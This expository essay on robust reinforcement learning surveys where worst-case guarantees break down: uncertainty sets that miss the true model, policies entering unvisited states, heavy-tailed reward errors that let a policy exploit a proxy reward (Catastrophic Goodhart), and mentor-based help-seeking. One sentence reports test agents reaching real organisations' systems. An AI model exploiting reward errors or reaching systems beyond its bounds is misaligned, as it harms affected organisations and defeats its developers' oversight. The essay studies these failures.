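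Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a reinforcement learning agent to maximise info-gap robustness, or one that trains neural networks at several radii and uses info-gap to choose between them. The second experiment would need little new technology. Researchers could train robot policies at several radii, choose one by its robustness at a fixed requirement and another by its average simulated return, and compare their failure rates on real floors.

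## Where do the worst-case guarantees fail?

A worst-case guarantee is a mathematical result, so it holds whenever its assumptions do. But some of those assumptions are almost never exactly true, and training tends to steer the policy toward situations where they are false. A guarantee can also be true but useless to the developer.

### The true model is outside the set

A worst-case guarantee covers only the models in the uncertainty set. Liu, Sun and Zheng, for example, assume that the true reward is one of the rewards with correlation r. This kind of assumption is hard to believe for simulators. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it, so a family of models that included an exact description would be too large to work with.

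Robust training can even leave a policy more exposed to errors outside the set of models it was trained on. Suppose a robot's simulator has only flat floors with a wall on every side. A policy trained for the worst wheel slip may learn to drive close to the edge of the room, because the walls will stop any slide. In a real house, the robot could then slide down a staircase that opens off one edge. A policy trained without slip might have stayed in the middle of the room. In 2026, AI developers including Anthropic disclosed that agents in misconfigured security tests had reached real organisations' systems. A set of models that all treat the test network as sealed off does not include that outcome.

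A developer can test the whole set at once by looking for results that are unlikely under every model in it. Suppose no model in the set gives the robot more than a 3% chance of getting stuck on a trip. If it gets stuck on 10 of its first 100 real trips, the set is almost certainly wrong, because even under the most pessimistic model the chance of getting stuck that often is less than one in 1,000. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the set is right, since 100 good trips on flat floors don't test the models' predictions about stairs.

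Robust methods still assume less than ordinary training, which relies on a single simulator and reward model being correct. A larger set of candidates is less likely to leave out the truth, but only for the kinds of error that the developer thought to include.

### The new policy goes where the reference policy never went

The correlation r between proxy and true reward is an average over the states the reference policy visits, so the imagined adversary can make the true reward arbitrarily low in any other state without changing r. The bound on the true gain divides the new policy's visits to each state by the reference policy's. If the new policy visits a state the reference policy never does, the divisor is zero and the distance X becomes infinite. Liu, Sun and Zheng's theorem therefore applies only to policies that visit only states that the reference policy also visits.

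Some of the policies that Liu, Sun and Zheng tested entered unvisited states. Liu, Sun and Zheng left out every run where this happened, computed the worst-case return from the remaining runs, and reported separately how much time the policy spent in unvisited states. The resulting figure covers only the runs that stayed in visited states, so the policy's actual worst case may be much worse.

Suppose nine runs in ten never enter an unvisited state, and their worst-case gain over the reference policy is 0.5 standard deviations. The method reports 0.5 because it excludes the tenth run. If that run's gain could be as low as −20, the worst case over all runs is −1.55. If nothing limits how bad it could be, the worst case has no lower bound. The share of time spent in unvisited states can understate how much the method excludes. If every run has 100 equally weighted steps and one of them is in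 an unvisited state, the policy spends only 1% of its time there, but the method excludes every run.

A developer can get a finite bound by limiting how bad an outcome can be, then counting how often the policy leaves familiar ground. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, does this for an agent that plans with a learned predictor of its environment. The theorem compares the learned predictor with the ideal one that it approximates, which is the real environment itself if only one environment is possible. With returns between 0 and 1,

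error in a policy's value ≤ δ + √(0.35 × c × η).

Here η is the predictor's error over a whole training episode, measured as KL divergence in bits. The developer can choose any c ≥ 1, and δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation it reaches more than c times as often as the training data did.

The proof uses a hybrid predictor, which follows the ideal predictor until the policy first enters a poorly covered situation, then switches to the learned one. The hybrid differs from the ideal predictor only in episodes where this switch happens, which have probability δ. Before the switch, all situations are well covered, so the hybrid differs from the learned predictor only there, with a total error of at most c × η. Applying a standard inequality to that error gives the square-root term.

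Suppose η is 0.0001 bits and the policy has a 2% chance of entering situations that it reaches more than 100 times as often as they appear in the data. The value error is then at most 0.02 + 0.059, or about 8 points on a scale of 100. Some of these situations may not appear in the data at all. Suwandi gives examples to show that neither term can be dropped.

Planning can select a predictor's errors even when they are very rare in the data. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row between two actions, and the data come from choosing by coin toss. The predictor correctly values every sequence but one at 0.5. It values the remaining sequence at 0.75, but the true value is 0.25. That sequence appears about once in a million episodes, so the predictor's average error is less than a millionth of a bit. The planner chooses it because its predicted value is highest, and gets 0.25 less than any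 other sequence would have given. This doesn't violate the bound, because δ is 1 unless c is above a million, but a developer who looked only at the average error would have expected almost no loss.

Developers could estimate δ by running the new policy under supervision and stopping each run at its first unfamiliar state. Suwandi doesn't claim that they can work out δ from any given dataset.

### The search doesn't find the worst case

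The theorems also assume that the search finds the worst model in the set. If the search misses it, the policy looks more robust than it is, as with info-gap robustness. A weak adversary in adversarial training has the same effect.

With reward errors, the worst case has a formula, but it depends on L, the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's, which a discriminator network has to estimate. In the earlier example, an action whose frequency rises from one step in a million to one in a hundred adds 100 to X. If the discriminator wrongly estimates a ratio of 1, the action adds nothing. For the earlier policy with m = 2 and an estimated X of 10, the guaranteed gain at r = 0.9 is +0.73, but including the missing 100 lowers it to −2.69.

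Liu, Sun and Zheng's bound on the discriminator's error averages over the reference policy's visits. Missing the rare action adds only 0.01 to that average, so a discriminator can have a low average error and still make the guarantee badly wrong.

Training the discriminator for longer kept ORPO's policies closer to states the reference policy had visited, but it may not be enough. In the pandemic and glucose problems, the discriminator flagged no unvisited states for any policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng warn that this could be because the network still wasn't fully trained or couldn't detect rare events outside the reference policy's data. They leave a more reliable method to future work.

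One check is to train a larger discriminator from a new starting point and see whether X rises. Another is to add a few deliberately strange steps to the new policy's data and see whether the discriminator detects them.

For some sets, the developer can avoid the problem by approaching the worst case from below. With a KL set of radius h, the lowest possible average is at least

−b × log(average of e^(−value/b)) − b × h

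for *any* positive b, and the best choice of b gives the exact answer. Take the earlier example in which three next states are worth 20, 10 and 0, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average value is 16. With a radius of 0.1, setting b to 10 gives 12.2, and the best value, about 17, gives 12.8. A developer who stops searching too early gets a guarantee that is lower than necessary, but still true. This works when the nominal probabilities are known. Errors in estimating them can still make the result too high.

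### Rare reward errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual KL penalty gives no protection against some kinds of reward error. They named the problem after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.

Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. One theorem shows that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any KL limit, however small, some policies within the limit earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy.

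Suppose the reward model overrates every response by at least 1 point, and the chance that it overrates one by more than t points is 1/t³. A new policy copies the reference policy 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise picks a response that the reward model overrates by more than a million points. This raises the average proxy reward by about 1,500 points, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.041. The average true reward hardly changes, because 999 responses in 1,000 are the same as before. Picking even more extreme responses, even less often, sends the proxy reward towards infinity and the KL divergence towards zero, so multiplying the KL penalty by a thousand wouldn't help.

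If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, gaining 1,500 points from errors would require a KL divergence of nearly 1,500. Kwa and colleagues also proved that for such *light-tailed* errors, weakening the penalty raises the true reward, provided the tails are light enough and the error is independent of the true reward. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/b). When the score is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, this factor is the product of one term for each, and the true-reward term favours good responses just as it would if there were no error. Independence is a strong condition. A reward model that overrates long answers violates it if long answers also tend to be better or worse than short ones.

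Random samples can't show how heavy the tail is, because nobody will ever draw a response with a probability of one in 10^18, so Kwa and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for responses with extreme scores. The reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, so the theorem describes a possible failure rather than one found in those models. If a model has a finite number of possible responses, its proxy reward has a maximum, but a very high maximum can do nearly as much damage as unlimited reward.

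Some methods replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared distance. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) does this for training on preference data, and ORPO and the maximin method for correlated rewards also use it. If the error has a standard deviation of s under the reference policy, a new policy at chi-squared distance X from the reference can gain at most s√X from the error. In the example s is 0.87, so gaining 1,500 points requires an X of at least 3 million, which would bring a very large penalty. This protection can fail if the chance of an error above t falls only as fast as 1/t², because the standard deviation is then infinite, and the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward may not exist either.

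A simpler remedy is to cap the scores. If they all lie between 0 and 10, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.041 can gain at most 1.4 points. But all responses that would have scored above the cap then receive the same score.

### The environment reacts to the policy

An ordinary uncertainty set doesn't depend on which policy the developer chooses, but people adapt to how a robot behaves. Once a family learns that the vacuum steers around toys, they may stop picking them up. The worst-case guarantee covers every model in the set, so it still holds if all such reactions stay within the set. It can fail if the developer based the set on data from the reference policy, because the people in that data were reacting to a robot that behaved differently. A small trial can reveal this if the developer compares how people behave in the same situations under each policy.

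The maximin rule can lead to a bad choice even when the guarantee holds, as in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the agent treats the contents as fixed but unknown, the worst case is an empty closed box, so it takes both boxes to guarantee $1. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking both boxes earns $2 on average, while taking only the closed box earns $9.

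Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020, lets the uncertainty set depend on the policy. For each action, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives. The agent then chooses a policy by maxmin expected utility. It can still put ordinary probabilities on things it has grounds to estimate. When it observes something, it keeps a record of the value it had expected in the cases that didn't occur, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

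This also partly addresses the problem that the true model may lie outside the set, because a hypothesis can describe some of the world precisely and leave the rest unspecified. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot has fairly exact probabilities for its own movements but only a set of distributions for the behaviour of people, who may change from day to day and react to what the robot did before. The agent learns from the real environment, so it doesn't need a simulator at the centre of the set.

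Appel and Kosoy bound the agent's *regret*, the total reward it would have earned by getting the maximin value every time, minus what it actually earned. They use this standard instead of the best policy in hindsight because earlier work had shown that, in some problems of this kind, regret against the best policy grows exponentially with the length of an episode. In problems with a small number of states, their bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, T, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes about 4 times as many episodes instead of 8. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they don't know whether an efficient one can match it. The bound also requires at least one hypothesis to contain the environment's real behaviour, though this is a weaker assumption than usual.

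Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). In Newcomb's problem with the payoffs above, it made the best choice when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, taking only the closed box. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

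In another experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent did have to learn which of two arms was which. One gave 1 point 70% of the time and the other gave 1 point 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table did, and always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

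| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. That is 99 times the 0.4 points lost by pulling the worse arm once, so in a typical run it pulled the worse arm almost every time. Judging by the regrets, each pull of the dangerous arm in a risky world loses 9.6 points on average. Ignoring what an agent might learn by trying that arm, avoiding it is therefore better on average when the chance of a risky world is above 4%.

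These problems are tiny, with no states, few outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems and neural networks to future work, and acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

### The guarantee is true but too weak

A guarantee can hold and still be *vacuous*, meaning that it rules out nothing the developer was worried about. For example, the maximin policies for correlated rewards described earlier have negative worst-case returns. Suwandi's bound is vacuous whenever c × η is above about 2.9 bits, because the bound is then above 1 and the value error can't exceed 1. With c = 100, the predictor's error over a whole episode must be at most 0.00007 bits to bring the square-root term down to 0.05.

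The bound is weakest in the rare situations where the developer most needs it. Suppose a robot vacuum's predictor has an average error of 0.0001 bits, and the vacuum ends up with one wheel over the stairs once in 10,000 training episodes. All of the error could be in those episodes, so the predictor's error from that point on could be as large as 1 bit, and the square-root term is at least 0.59. Suwandi proves that this loss of accuracy can't be avoided in general.

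A developer can easily detect a vacuous guarantee by comparing it with the reference policy's return and the lowest possible return. A weak guarantee isn't evidence that a policy is bad, because the bound may be loose. The developer can keep using the reference policy while running real trials to find out whether the new one is better.

A strong guarantee can also be about the wrong quantity. Worst-case return is usually an average over runs, so a guaranteed return of 95 out of 100 allows a 5% chance of a run that earns nothing. Discounting also gives late disasters very little weight. If the discount factor g is 0.99 and the vacuum earns 1 point per step until it falls down the stairs at step 500, its discounted return is only 0.7 points below the 100 that a robot that never falls would earn. A developer who cares about falls should report their probability separately or include a limit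 on it in the requirement.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong without this assumption, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't find out by trying, because it never gets a second choice. Maximin doesn't help either, since the worst case is the same for both actions. Some definitions of regret treat an agent that has chosen Hell as a success, because they only measure whether it does as well as possible from where it now is.

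Plaut and colleagues' solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, such as a human driver in a self-driving car, who shows it what to do in the current state:

1. A learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent checks whether the mentor has already shown it that action in a similar state, meaning one within a set distance of the current one.
3. If so, the agent takes the action.
4. If not, it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and remembers the state.

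Suppose a robot vacuum's algorithm proposes driving forward at the top of the stairs. If its owner has only shown it driving forward in the middle of a room, the current state isn't close enough to any state where it has seen that action, so it asks for help. The agent also asks at random from time to time so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

Over T steps, both the number of questions the agent asks and the reward it loses compared with the mentor provably grow more slowly than T. The agent therefore comes to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Its total chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period also provably exceeds the mentor's by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as the planned period gets longer. A guarantee about the average loss per step wouldn't be enough to limit this chance, because a single crash hardly changes the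 average over a million steps.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- *A mentor:* somebody competent is always available to answer. The agent is compared only with the mentor, so if the mentor drives the robot down the stairs, the agent may do so too.
- *Local generalisation:* an action that the mentor shows in one state is nearly as good as the mentor's own choice in a similar state.
- *Exact distances:* the agent can measure how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.
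- *A known class of policies:* the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that isn't too complex.

At the stairs, a few centimetres separate a safe position from a fall, so local generalisation may seem to fail there. Plaut and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that a good state description would not treat two such positions as similar. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to find such a description or a distance measure that reflects it.

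The number of questions is a more practical obstacle. If n numbers describe the state, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. After a million steps, this factor is 3% when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100, ignoring constants. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

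An agent can also use its value estimates to decide when to ask for help. In *Golden Handcuffs*, a 2026 proposal by Ebtekar and Cohen, the agent hands control to a mentor when its estimate of the best achievable value falls below a threshold. Suwandi analyzes how errors in a learned predictor affect such a rule. If returns range from −9 to 1 and the predictor can misjudge any policy's value by at most 5% of that range, the estimate can be up to 0.5 too high. Raising the threshold by 0.5 therefore ensures that the agent hands over control whenever an agent with the ideal predictor would.

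An agent that asks for help at the right times may still act unsafely the rest of the time. In Suwandi's example, two tasks are equally likely. Only action 0 succeeds in the first task, and only action 1 succeeds in the second. The agent doesn't know which task it has, so both actions look equally good, and neither looks bad enough to make it ask for help. With the ideal predictor, the agent breaks the tie in favour of action 0. With a predictor that overrates action 1 even slightly, it picks action 1. In the first task, the agent with the ideal predictor never fails and the other always does, although both ask for help at exactly the same times.
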